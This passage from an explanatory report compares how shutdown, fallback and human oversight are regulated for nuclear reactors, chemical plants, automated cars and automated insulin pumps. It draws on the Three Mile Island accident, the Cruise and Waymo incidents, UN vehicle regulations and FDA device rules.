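All these requirements may change. According to the NRC, its reforms under a 2025 executive order will re-examine its rules comprehensively, including Part 50.

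### Three Mile Island

A reactor stays safe after a trip only if it is cooled, because radioactive material in the fuel goes on producing heat. A reactor with 3,000 megawatts of thermal power still gives off very roughly 200 megawatts just after a trip and 40 an hour later. Criteria 34 and 35 in the Code of Federal Regulations therefore require systems that remove this heat and that cool the core if coolant escapes. The system for removing leftover heat must work even after a single failure, with power from only the plant's own supply or only the grid.

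On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania turned down the cooling to a reactor that was losing coolant. Early that morning, the pumps that fed water to Unit 2's steam generators had stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds, as designed. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and coolant drained out through it. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light in the control room went out, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

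About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the reactor. The reactor was losing water through a leak, but steam forming in the system pushed up the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system. The operators saw the level rising and concluded that the reactor had too much water. Their training had warned them against letting the tank fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. Within a few minutes they shut off one emergency pump and cut back the flow from the other. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a second valve to stop the leak. About half of the core melted, but the containment building held most of the radioactive material.

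A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny concluded later that year that the accident would have remained minor if the staff had left the emergency cooling on. This is the best-known argument for limiting human intervention in a protective action. The operators were attentive and careful, but they acted on a mistaken picture of the reactor. The automatic system correctly started the cooling in response to low pressure, and used no other information about the reactor's condition.

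A rule on completing protective actions would probably not have stopped the operators from turning the water down. The 1971 predecessor of IEEE 603 already contained such a rule, but it chiefly prevents equipment from resetting itself, and the pumps were already delivering water when the operators intervened. The operators lacked a clear condition for reducing the flow. In April 1979 the NRC told operators of similar reactors to leave automatically started injection running until the plant met specified conditions, such as coolant at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point. Operators could still stop the pumps, but no longer just because the level in one tank was high.

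An NRC review plan for reactor trip systems lists two other requirements that followed the accident. Plants must indicate when a safety system is bypassed or out of order, and they must have an anticipatory trip, which shuts down the reactor when the main water supply or the turbine fails, before the pressure has time to rise.

### Shutting down a chemical plant

A chemical plant may hold material that is hot, under pressure and still reacting, so a sudden loss of power can cause the accident that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Consider a tank in which two liquids react and give off heat. A safe emergency shutdown might proceed as follows:

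1. Close the feed valve, so that no fresh material enters.
2. Keep the cooling water and the stirrer running while the material already in the tank finishes reacting.
3. If the temperature still rises, inject a substance that stops the reaction, or release the pressure to a system that can treat the gas.
4. Turn off the stirrer and the cooling once the contents are cold.

Cutting all the power first stops the stirrer and cooling while the reaction continues. Restarting the stirrer later can be worse, since it may suddenly mix liquids that had settled into layers. The shutdown procedure resembles a category 1 machine stop but may take hours.

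In the United States, the central rule is the Code of Federal Regulations' *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119), which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration enforces. Employers must write procedures that state when an emergency shutdown is required and assign responsibility for it to "qualified operators", so that the shutdown is safe and timely. The US rule on chemical accident prevention uses the same wording in its *Operating procedures* section.

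The OSHA rule lets the employer set the shutdown limits. The employer knows the process best but also loses money when it stops. The rule's other requirements partly offset this conflict of interest. Operators need refresher training at least every three years, and the employer must certify each year that the procedures are current, inspect and test emergency shutdown systems, and keep a record of each test.

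The rule requires a written procedure for restarting after an emergency shutdown, but no outside body has to approve the restart. It requires a formal safety review before startup only for new plants and significant modifications, so a plant that shut down because of a misread gauge could restart on the employer's own judgement.

Letting only qualified operators decide on a shutdown protects against a badly ordered one, but it excludes other people who may see the danger first. As Perez explains, federal law gives other employees only a right to refuse work that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California went further with a refinery rule that guarantees every employee the authority to recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one.

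Qualified people can also misread the evidence. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms signalled high pressure in the pipework. Staff attributed this to a familiar problem with condensed water, but the cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical. Four workers died in the release that followed.

In the US, an OSHA inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant. The Secretary of Labor must ask a federal court for an order, and the law provides for a shutdown in "a safe and orderly manner". In the EU, the Seveso Directive on major accident hazards requires member states to prohibit the use of a plant whose safety measures are seriously deficient.

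IEC's *Functional safety* standard, IEC 61511, grades each automatic safety function by how rarely it may fail when needed. At level 1, a function may fail between 1 time in 10 and 1 in 100, and each higher level is ten times stricter. The control system must be separate enough that its faults do not compromise the safety function. Unless the plant's safety specification provides otherwise, operators must have a manual shutdown control that bypasses the safety computer, and the plant must stay in its safe state until someone resets it.

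The OSHA rule requires employers to document that their equipment follows "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". This gives IEC 61511, a voluntary standard, considerable legal weight, even though the rule does not mention it. Most shutdown valves move to their safe position when they lose power, although Perez notes that the standard does not require this.

Separation between control and protection relies on nobody deliberately attacking both. In 2017 investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, that was built to reprogram the safety controllers in a Saudi petrochemical plant. They discovered it because it accidentally put the controllers into their safe state, which shut down the plant. The fail-safe design worked, but an attacker who avoided this mistake could have left the plant running without protection.

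### Guidance on AI in industrial control

Companies can use AI to adjust a process or predict when a pump will fail without giving it any part in the shutdown system. The main international guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, where operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in total, published it in December 2025. It only advises operators of critical infrastructure, but the EU AI Act sets binding requirements for some of their AI systems.

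CISA and its partners warn that models of the process can drift over time and that safety processes can be bypassed. Both risks bear directly on shutdown. For example, a model trained on a clean heat exchanger may misjudge the temperature after deposits have built up for a year. According to a summary by Cyber Compliance Watch, the four principles are to understand AI's risks, consider carefully where to use it, set up governance and testing, and build in safety practices. These safety practices include human oversight and incident response plans that cover AI.

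The Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, in September 2024. Under its approach, the care an AI system needs depends on the consequences of its failure and its degree of autonomy. So a program that sorts maintenance reports for an engineer would need far less evidence than one that moves control rods. The paper sets out shared principles but creates no new legal requirements.

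The NRC's draft guide of December 2025 has no rules specifically for AI, but it requires safety systems to be "predictable and repeatable", which the NRC takes to mean that the same input signals always produce the same output signals. A model that kept learning in operation, or that chose among outputs at random, could hardly comply. A neural network with fixed settings might, since it can return the same answer every time. The answer could still be wrong, so a designer would also have to show how the network behaves in conditions missing from its training data.

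The draft also mentions hardware that lets data travel in only one direction as an acceptable way to prevent unauthorised access. Such a link would be a practical way to keep AI outside the protection system, because an AI program could read data from the safety instruments but would have no electronic path for changing a trip limit.

Even with a one-way link, AI in the control system can make shutdowns necessary more often. Suppose a process reaches its trip limit once in ten years and the shutdown system fails 1 time in 1,000. An accident would then occur about once in 10,000 years. If an AI controller ran the process closer to the limit to save energy, and the process then reached the limit every year, an accident would occur about once in 1,000 years with the same shutdown equipment.

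## Automated road vehicles: handing back control, pulling over and remote supervision

Unlike a reactor or a chemical plant, which shuts down in place in surroundings its designers know, an automated car has to find a place to stop while moving among other road users, and some of the places it can reach are dangerous. The rules depend first on whether someone in the car must be ready to drive. On the usual scale, published by the engineering association SAE International, a level 3 system drives by itself but may require a person to take over. A level 4 system can stop the car without anyone's help, but it works only in the places and conditions its maker designed it for.

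### Cars that keep a driver in reserve

UN Regulation 157, written by the vehicle rules forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), is the main international rule for level 3 cars. The United Nations lists 57 parties to it. The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car in place of the driver on motorway-type roads, according to *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2026) from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency. The original text took effect in January 2021 and allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, according to *UN R157*, a page on the online rule tracker GlobalAutoRegs. UNECE's *UN R157* (2022), the proposal behind the revised *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions on changing lanes.

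The car must check that the driver is in the seat, belted and able to respond. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two separate signs of availability, such as a blink, a deliberate head movement or a touch of the controls, in the last 30 seconds. The car then warns the driver. If the warning goes on for 15 seconds without effect, the car must issue a transition demand, the formal request to take over. These checks show that the driver is awake, but not that he or she understands the traffic, because someone absorbed in a film also blinks and moves their head.

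The demand must become more insistent within 4 seconds. The car must also suspend films and other non-driving activities on its own screens as soon as the demand begins, as UNECE explains in the introduction to an early text of the Regulation. The car cannot suspend activities on a phone the driver is holding.

If the driver does not respond to a demand to take over, the car may begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand started. After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre at once. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared, until it stops or the driver takes over. The original rules kept the car in its lane, but the revised rules let manufacturers include lane changes so that the car can reach the hard shoulder.

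Under Regulation 157, the system switches off once the manoeuvre has brought the car to rest, and the car may not move away without manual input. The driver must turn the car off and on before using the system again. These steps establish that someone is awake at the controls, but the regulation does not require anyone to find out why the driver failed to respond.

A recorder stores the time of each activation, transition demand, driver takeover, minimum risk manoeuvre and detected collision. It must hold at least 2,500 entries, roughly six months of use. Investigators can use them to determine whether the driver or the system was in control when the car crashed, but not why the system steered or braked as it did, because the entries contain no camera images.

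### How far the car travels while it waits

At 130 km/h a car covers 36.1 metres per second, so it travels 361 metres during the 10-second wait. Braking to a stop at a constant 4 metres per second squared takes another 163 metres (*v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the initial speed and *a* the deceleration).

| Speed | Distance in 10 s | Braking distance | Total | Time to standstill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
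| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 14 s |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m | 17 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 19 s |

For events that can be expected, such as the end of the motorway, the Regulation requires the car to issue the takeover demand early enough that it can stop before the event even if the driver never reacts. At 130 km/h, that means issuing the demand more than half a kilometre ahead.

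A lorry that sheds its load 150 metres ahead leaves no such margin. The timing condition would fail if the driver had to respond, so the car must brake or swerve by itself, and the Regulation requires it to be capable of such emergency manoeuvres. The driver in reserve can help when the road ends, the weather worsens or the sensors gradually degrade, but is of little use in a sudden emergency.

Checking whether the driver is available adds to the distance the car travels before it stops. Suppose a driver falls asleep just after last showing a sign of attention. The car may take 30 seconds to classify the driver as unavailable, warn for 15 seconds, wait another 10 and then brake for 9. If it held 130 km/h until it braked, it would travel about 2.1 kilometres in those 64 seconds. This delay is tolerable only while the automated system still works.

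Manufacturers must give drivers at least ten seconds to take back control. Experiments have found that drivers differ widely in how quickly they do this, and a driver may take the wheel in time but still misjudge the traffic.

### What counts as a minimal risk condition

A level 4 car cannot rely on anyone inside to take the wheel, so its fallback must end with the car bringing itself to a stop. SAE calls this stopped state a minimal risk condition. The Law Commission of England and Wales, in its 2023 advice on remote driving, described it as a stable, stopped condition to which a user or the automated system may bring a vehicle to reduce the risk of a collision. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry working paper from the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, adds that this applies when a trip "cannot or should not be completed".

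A minimal risk condition is a weaker notion than the safe state of a machine or a chemical plant, because it only has to carry less risk than driving on. A car with failing brakes that can get no further than the middle lane meets the definition by stopping there. A 2022 article from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society calls the term ambiguous and explains it as where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped.

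The UN's new rules use the term "mitigated risk condition" instead. Under the draft guidance accompanying them, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on. It may stop in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space. These places differ greatly in risk, and according to the guidance, the rules on driving performance do not specify the end state or how to reach it.

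SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) argues that the same standard applies whether or not a person is available to take over: when the system leaves the conditions it was designed for, it must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules. This leaves open how good the location has to be and how far a faulty car may drive to reach a better one.

### Remote driving and remote assistance

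Companies that run driverless cars employ people at a distance to help them. Britain has proposed sorting this help into four categories, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026):

- Remote driving: a person steers and brakes from elsewhere.
- Remote assistance: a person supplies information while the car goes on driving itself.
- Remote fleet management: a person observes the vehicles without driving them.
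- Remote termination: a person disables the automated driving features, which stay off until someone lifts the order.

*Automated vehicle safety reforms*, from Australia's National Transport Commission, gives examples of assistance: plotting a route around an obstacle, or confirming that the car's suggested route is appropriate. The car still does all the driving.

The distinction between remote driving and remote assistance matters most when the connection is slow. If the video and the remote driver's commands together take 0.3 seconds to travel, a car at 50 km/h covers 4.2 metres in that time, in addition to the distance it covers while the driver reacts. The same delay hardly matters for a remote assistant, because the car's own system must still avoid collisions. But an assistant who approves a bad route can still send the car into danger, and the system may have requested help because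 it had interpreted the scene poorly.

### Who must watch a car without a driver

Germany has had a law on driverless vehicles since July 2021, and a detailed ordinance followed in 2022. Each vehicle needs a technical supervisor, a natural person who can deactivate it and approve manoeuvres but does not have to watch it constantly. When the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a parked van, it must stop in a minimal risk condition, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. In Baum and Laux's terms, the supervisor is a gate for these manoeuvres, because they need approval, and otherwise a switch, because the supervisor can deactivate the vehicle.

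Under German law, the car must not carry out a manoeuvre specified by the supervisor if doing so would endanger people. It must instead go to a minimal risk condition, as it must if the radio link breaks. The law defines this condition more strictly than SAE does, requiring the car to stop at the safest place possible and switch on its hazard lights. The supervisor must then contact the passengers at once. A separate German ordinance has allowed remote steering on a trial basis since December 2025.

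Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention in the driving. A company therefore cannot get approval for a system that is safe only because someone watches it constantly. For journeys without a responsible person in the car, a licensed operator must detect problems and respond to them. The Act leaves the operator's detailed duties to later regulations. The government has planned to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services available from spring 2026.

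California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to test and deploy driverless cars. Its permit regulations, developed from 2018 onward, require a communication link through which a remote operator can follow the car's location and status and talk to passengers. Remote operators may be able to drive the car or bring it to a minimal risk condition, but the car must also be able to reach that condition without them. The DMV began a broad revision of these regulations in April 2025.

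Under a separate California statute, whose provisions apply from 1 July 2026, emergency services can send a company a message marking an area that its cars must avoid. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet, which can include hundreds of cars, to leave or stay away. Police can also issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Neither power lets an officer steer a car.

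The newest rules are UN Regulation 185 and its counterpart, Global Technical Regulation 26. The UN forum approved both on 24 June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. There are two because countries belong to two treaties. Under the 1958 treaty, countries recognise each other's approvals of vehicle types. The United States belongs only to the 1998 treaty. Each party to that treaty is expected to start incorporating a global regulation into national law, in whole or in part, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator. A party that finds it cannot do so must explain why in writing.

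Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early October 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the treaty's parties on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* expects it to take effect in January 2027.

*The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), by the cybersecurity company AUTOCRYPT, describes the fallback rules for two classes of driving feature. One class works without a fallback user. The other relies on one, and the system must verify that this person is ready before handing over control. If the person does not respond, the car must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition.

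The new rules contain little about remote overseers. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) counts 19 references to remote support in Regulation 185, which defines only remote termination. The proposal that the document summarises would add definitions of remote monitoring, assistance and intervention.

| Rules | Who watches | What that person may command | Status in October 2026 |
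|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | A technical supervisor, not continuously | Deactivate the car, approve or specify a manoeuvre | In force since 2021 |
| Britain | A licensed operator, if no responsible person is in the car | Left to regulations | Full effect planned for late 2027 |
| California | A remote operator who can follow the car's status | May include driving or stopping the car | In force, under revision since 2025 |
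| UN Regulation 185 | A fallback user, for features that need one | Take over driving; the rules also permit remote termination | Awaiting the end of the objection period |

The ability to stop a fleet remotely is also a target for attackers. The UK's *UN R155* (2026), a presentation on vehicle cybersecurity, notes that existing UN rules require manufacturers to manage risks from their suppliers but do not define how to manage risks from customers, such as a taxi company that runs the cars. If someone broke into the company's computers, a car might accept unauthorised requests. The UK suggests that manufacturers tell operators which security controls their workstations need.

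A passenger in the back of a driverless car may press a button to take control without being fit or able to drive. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council warned in September 2026 that Regulation 185 could be read as requiring the system to start handing over control whenever a user asks. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they propose that a feature without a fallback user should start handing over only if it can assess the person as available to drive. Under their proposal, the system would also reduce its steering and braking gradually as the person takes over, and could increase them again if the car responds unsafely.

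The five also want Regulation 185 to require that, when a handover begins, the car suspend any films and similar activities it provides, as Regulation 157 already does. The working group responsible for the amendments has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to roughly 7 miles per hour (11 km/h), and stopped with her still beneath it. Firefighters freed her, and she survived with serious injuries.

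The Cruise car's software detected a collision but classified it as a side impact. The car then tried to clear the lane without waiting for a remote employee to look at the scene. That is a sensible response to a scrape with another car, but it is disastrous when a person is underneath. A human driver who had just hit someone would normally get out and check, whereas the car could not reliably detect what was under it.

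The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars to install software that would keep a car stationary after a collision of this kind.

Much of the delay came from how the DMV learned of the dragging. The agency said that on the day after the crash, Cruise showed it a video that ended at the first stop, and that it received the full recording on 13 October. Cruise insisted it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video to regulators over poor internet connections and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. In September 2024 Cruise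 agreed to pay the federal regulator $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports and to accept stricter reporting requirements for at least two years.

The direct remedy was a change to one company's software, and the government's changes concerned disclosure. Another manufacturer's car could still make the same mistake unless its engineers had learned from this one on their own.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

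On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at junctions and stayed there, in some places several together, while other traffic tried to get past. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

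Waymo says that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as the law requires of human drivers, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But sometimes a car sent a request for a remote assistant to confirm its reading of the junction before it moved. The power cut produced so many requests at once that answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

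Suppose a hypothetical company has 1,000 cars and 30 remote assistants, and each request takes one minute to answer. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once per hour of driving, so about 16 cars are waiting at any time. In a blackout, each car asks once every 5 minutes of driving. The assistants can answer only 30 requests a minute, the number that 150 moving cars make. Cars therefore pile up at junctions until only 150 are still moving.

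| | Driving time between requests | Assistants | Cars moving | Cars stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 60 min | 30 | 984 | 16 |
| Blackout | 5 min | 30 | 150 | 850 |
| Blackout, twice the staff | 5 min | 60 | 300 | 700 |
| Blackout, fewer requests | 20 min | 30 | 600 | 400 |

In the second row, each stopped car waits about 28 minutes for a response that takes one minute to give. Doubling the staff helps less than reducing how often the cars need assistance. Waymo chose to reduce that need, announcing an update that gives its cars information about regional power failures so that they can cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. It also said it would revise its emergency procedures.

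So the immediate changes again came from the company itself. The blackout resembled the common-cause failures that nuclear engineers worry about, because a single event left hundreds of cars needing help at the same time. Germany's rule on lost radio links could cause a similar jam, because every driverless car in a city would have to stop if a power cut took down the mobile network. Britain has suggested that the UN group consider requirements for how a car performs when expected remote support does not arrive. In the United States, NHTSA opened a consultation in July 2026 on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on remote assistance.

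### Recalls by software

US law applies the same rules to recalls carried out by software update, such as the 2023 Tesla recall, and recalls that require a garage visit. Once a manufacturer determines that a defect affects safety, it must notify NHTSA within five working days and then provide a free remedy.

Waymo's recall of December 2025 tested how well this works for a driverless fleet. In September, a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around a school bus that had stopped to let children off, with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, had used cameras on its buses to count about twenty similar violations since the start of the school year.

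Waymo corrected the software quickly, updating all of its roughly 3,000 affected cars by 17 November, several weeks before it filed the recall. But the Austin school district reported further violations after Waymo had made changes meant to solve the problem, and asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. Waymo declined. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, opened its own inquiry.

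A fix to driving software is harder to verify than a replaced brake hose, which a mechanic can inspect, because the manufacturer has to show that the car now behaves correctly in a situation that varies with light, traffic and the position of the bus. A completion rate of 100% means that the software was delivered, but it is not evidence that the software works. The best evidence in Austin came from cameras that neither Waymo nor the regulator controlled.

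Some manufacturers' newer designs use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from interpreting camera images to choosing a path, which may make faults harder to trace. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan warned the UN working group in October 2026 that such systems make it harder to find the root causes of an accident. An engineer might retrain the model on more examples of school buses without being able to say which part of the old behaviour was at fault, or what else the retraining changed.

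UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have a management system for controlling and documenting software updates. By contrast, medical regulators can also approve certain planned software changes in advance. The Netherlands has proposed a further management system for AI, which would cover data, testing, change control and monitoring in operation. In its paper, it says one advantage is that authorities could avoid approving each model update separately. That would speed up corrections, but it would also leave more of the judgement about whether a correction works to the company that caused the fault.

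### How regulators learn of faults

The US federal government does not approve car designs before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA relies on learning about faults afterwards. Its main tool for automated vehicles is a 2021 standing order that requires companies to report crashes. Since a 2025 revision, companies have had to report the most serious crashes within five days. NHTSA has asked for permission to continue collecting this data for three more years. NHTSA (2026) describes the modified version as less burdensome and more focused on safety-critical information.

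If a car stands at a dark junction for half an hour but hits nobody, the stoppage itself may not produce a crash report. UN Regulation 185 goes beyond crash reporting by requiring manufacturers to monitor their cars in service and report certain failures. Officials explained in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) that the new rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on a manufacturer's safety management, its in-service reports and its safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

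Even so, the reporting duty has a gap that covers the Cruise and Waymo cases. Manufacturers must report when a car needs to reach a mitigated risk condition and fails. SAE's *ADS* (2026) notes that they need not report when the car reaches one but stops in an unsafe place, a term the regulation does not define, or when conflicts arise on the way there. A manufacturer might therefore not have to report a car that stopped across the exit of a fire station.

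Regulators would also like to find problems before anyone gets hurt. The European Commission has presented research that tested measures of risk, such as the distance to the vehicle in front, on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When one crash and one stretch of normal driving are picked at random, the distance measure ranks the crash as riskier 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In practice, most alarms would still be false, because normal driving is vastly more common than crashing. The recordings also come from human drivers, whose mistakes may differ from those of software.

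When a regulator does find a fault, its powers to respond can be too blunt. California's suspension of Cruise took effect immediately and had no end date, which suited a case of serious danger and missing information. The same measure would be harsh for a fleet that handles one type of junction badly, and a regulator who expects to be seen as overreacting may wait too long. The DMV sought narrower options in its 2025 proposals, such as limiting the size of a fleet or where and when it may drive. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, AAMVA (2026), proposes a similar range of responses at international level, from notifying the manufacturer to temporary restrictions. It also proposes a shared database of incidents, so that regulators would learn of faults found in other countries.

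### Whether a stationary car is a safe one

There is a good case for stopping an automated car whenever it is unclear how it should proceed. A stationary car cannot run anyone over, can stay stopped without working sensors, and gives a remote assistant time to think. On a quiet street with a limit of 30 km/h, other drivers can easily see it and go around.

On a motorway the argument is much weaker. Suppose an automated car stops in its lane just beyond a bend, where following drivers can see it from 100 metres away. A driver arriving at 130 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 54 metres before braking. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, would take another 93 metres, but only 46 remain, so the driver hits the stationary car at more than 90 km/h. The automated car might have avoided the collision by continuing slowly for another 200 metres to a lay-by, if it was still able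 to.

The Cruise crash is evidence against always preferring to pull over. The car had already stopped, and it did further harm by moving again to reach a better stopping place. The choice between stopping at once and pulling over should therefore depend on what has gone wrong. A car that may have hit a person should stay where it is until someone has checked, while one that has only lost a sensor on a fast road should usually keep moving slowly towards the shoulder. Distinguishing these situations is difficult for a system that is damaged or has misinterpreted events, and Cruise's system failed to do it.

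During San Francisco's blackout, Waymo cars stopped to wait for answers from remote staff. Waiting was cautious, and one waiting car at a junction is a nuisance, but many can block a fire engine. An approval test of a single vehicle will not find this problem, because it depends on the size of the fleet, the number of remote staff and how many cars need help at the same moment.

The UN group has begun to consider these questions but has not answered them. In July 2026 it removed wording about the chosen stop location from its draft guidance on reporting, and agreed to work later on cases where the location may have contributed to a collision. In September, Britain's list of open points included what a car should do after reaching its mitigated risk condition, including what it must record and whether its driving features should stay switched off. None of the four sets of rules compared above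 includes a general limit on how long a driverless car may stand in a traffic lane before someone has to move it.

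## Automated insulin delivery: when stopping is itself dangerous

A stopped insulin pump withholds a drug that its wearer needs to live, whereas a stationary car can usually wait for help. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body take up sugar from the blood. Many wear an automated insulin delivery system, in which a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm works out a dose, and a pump delivers it. Later readings show the dose's effect, and the algorithm uses them to adjust the next dose.

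The wearer is usually both patient and overseer, and sleeps through about a third of the system's operation. With most systems, the wearer must still announce meals and confirm the large doses (boluses) that go with them. The algorithm adjusts the steady background supply (the basal rate) without the wearer's approval. The wearer can also turn the algorithm off. The Omnipod 5, a widely used system, has a manual mode for this, according to clearance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025).

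### Why zero is not a safe dose

Too much insulin lowers glucose until the wearer becomes confused, loses consciousness or dies. With too little, glucose rises and the body burns fat and produces acids, a condition called diabetic ketoacidosis that can also kill. MobiHealthNews reported that when the FDA authorised the first controller of this type in 2019, the agency warned that lost communication between the devices could lead to either harm.

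Insulin keeps working for several hours after it is delivered, so stopping the pump does not undo earlier doses. Suppose a wearer's glucose is 250 mg/dL, the target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50. The right correction is (250 − 110)/50 = 2.8 units. If the algorithm did not account for earlier doses and gave this correction at each of three successive readings, before the first dose had taken effect, it would deliver 8.4 units, enough to lower glucose by 420 mg/dL.

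The delay also matters when the sensor fails. Suppose it fails at night, when the same wearer has a glucose of 150 and needs 0.8 units an hour to keep it there. The algorithm had been delivering 2 units an hour for a late dinner, which is now absorbed.

| What the pump does next | Units per hour | Change in glucose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | +40 mg/dL an hour | 390 after six hours |
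| Repeats the last command | 2 | −60 mg/dL an hour | 70 after 80 minutes |
| Delivers the preset basal rate | 0.8 | None | Stays at 150 |
| Delivers the preset rate after exercise has halved the wearer's need | 0.8 | −20 mg/dL an hour | 70 after four hours |

(Doctors usually treat anything below 70 as low. The sums leave out insulin's delay, so the real changes would start later and also continue for longer after someone intervened.)

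The preset basal rate is therefore the usual fallback. The doctor and patient choose it in advance, so it reflects some human judgement about that patient's needs, but it can still be wrong on a given night, as in the last row.

The Omnipod 5 switches to a limited mode after 20 minutes without sensor data, according to an FDA summary republished by Innolitics, a consultancy. In this mode it delivers no more than the preset basal rate. It returns to full automation as soon as it receives a valid reading, without the wearer's confirmation. Industrial machines are not allowed to restart automatically after an emergency stop, but the wearer of an insulin pump may be asleep, and waiting until morning for confirmation would prolong the less precise treatment.

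Briefly stopping insulin can be good treatment when glucose is low and the sensor works. FDA's *Product Classification* database has a separate category for controllers that suspend insulin at set thresholds and later resume it. The sensor makes the pause safe because, without glucose readings, the controller could not detect that insulin had been off for too long.

### What the US rules require

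The FDA regulates the controller and the pump as separate devices so that companies can combine products from different makers. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) and *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) set "special controls", which are binding requirements for one type of device. Both classifications began with requests from the manufacturer Tandem Diabetes Care. A later manufacturer must meet the same controls and show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the predicate.

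| Situation | Controller (21 CFR 862.1356) | Pump (21 CFR 880.5730) |
|---|---|---|
| Lost connection | Maintain safe therapy during the interruption and afterwards | The same, for example by reverting to a preset safe rate |
| Data outside the specified range | Continue to operate safely | The same |
| Faults in delivery | Log faults that the pump reports | Detect hazards such as a blocked tube |
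| Records | Commands, confirmations, malfunctions, alarms, responses to alarms, connections made and lost | The same, plus all drug delivered |
| Tests with people | Show that intended users can operate it safely | The same |

These are mostly performance rules. The controller regulation repeatedly requires measures that are "appropriate, as determined by FDA", and sets no maximum time without sensor data. The Omnipod's 20-minute limit is a design choice that the FDA reviewed, and another maker could justify a different figure. This flexibility suits devices that predict glucose differently, but patients cannot find the limit for their device in the law.

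A blocked tube accidentally stops insulin delivery, and it is harder to notice than an empty battery because the pump's motor keeps running. If a pump sounds its alarm once 2 units have backed up behind the blockage, the alarm takes two and a half hours to sound at 0.8 units an hour, and ten hours for a small child on 0.2 units an hour. The pump rule therefore requires makers to show that the device detects blockages within a "clinically relevant timeframe" at every rate a user can program.

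When three companies supply the sensor, controller and pump, the records help investigators find out whose product failed. A wearer may fall unconscious because the sensor gave a false reading, the controller miscalculated or the pump delivered more than the controller ordered. Investigators can often tell which by comparing the commands with the confirmations and the doses delivered. The controller's maker must also have a plan for dividing complaints, investigations and reports of injuries among the manufacturers. The rules require the records to remain accessible for an "adequate period" but don't define its length.

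The controller may work only with glucose sensors and insulin pumps that the FDA has cleared for such use or otherwise found suitable. Its label must warn against use in children unless data show it is safe for them, and must report how often severe low glucose and ketoacidosis occurred in the clinical study.

### Returning control to the wearer

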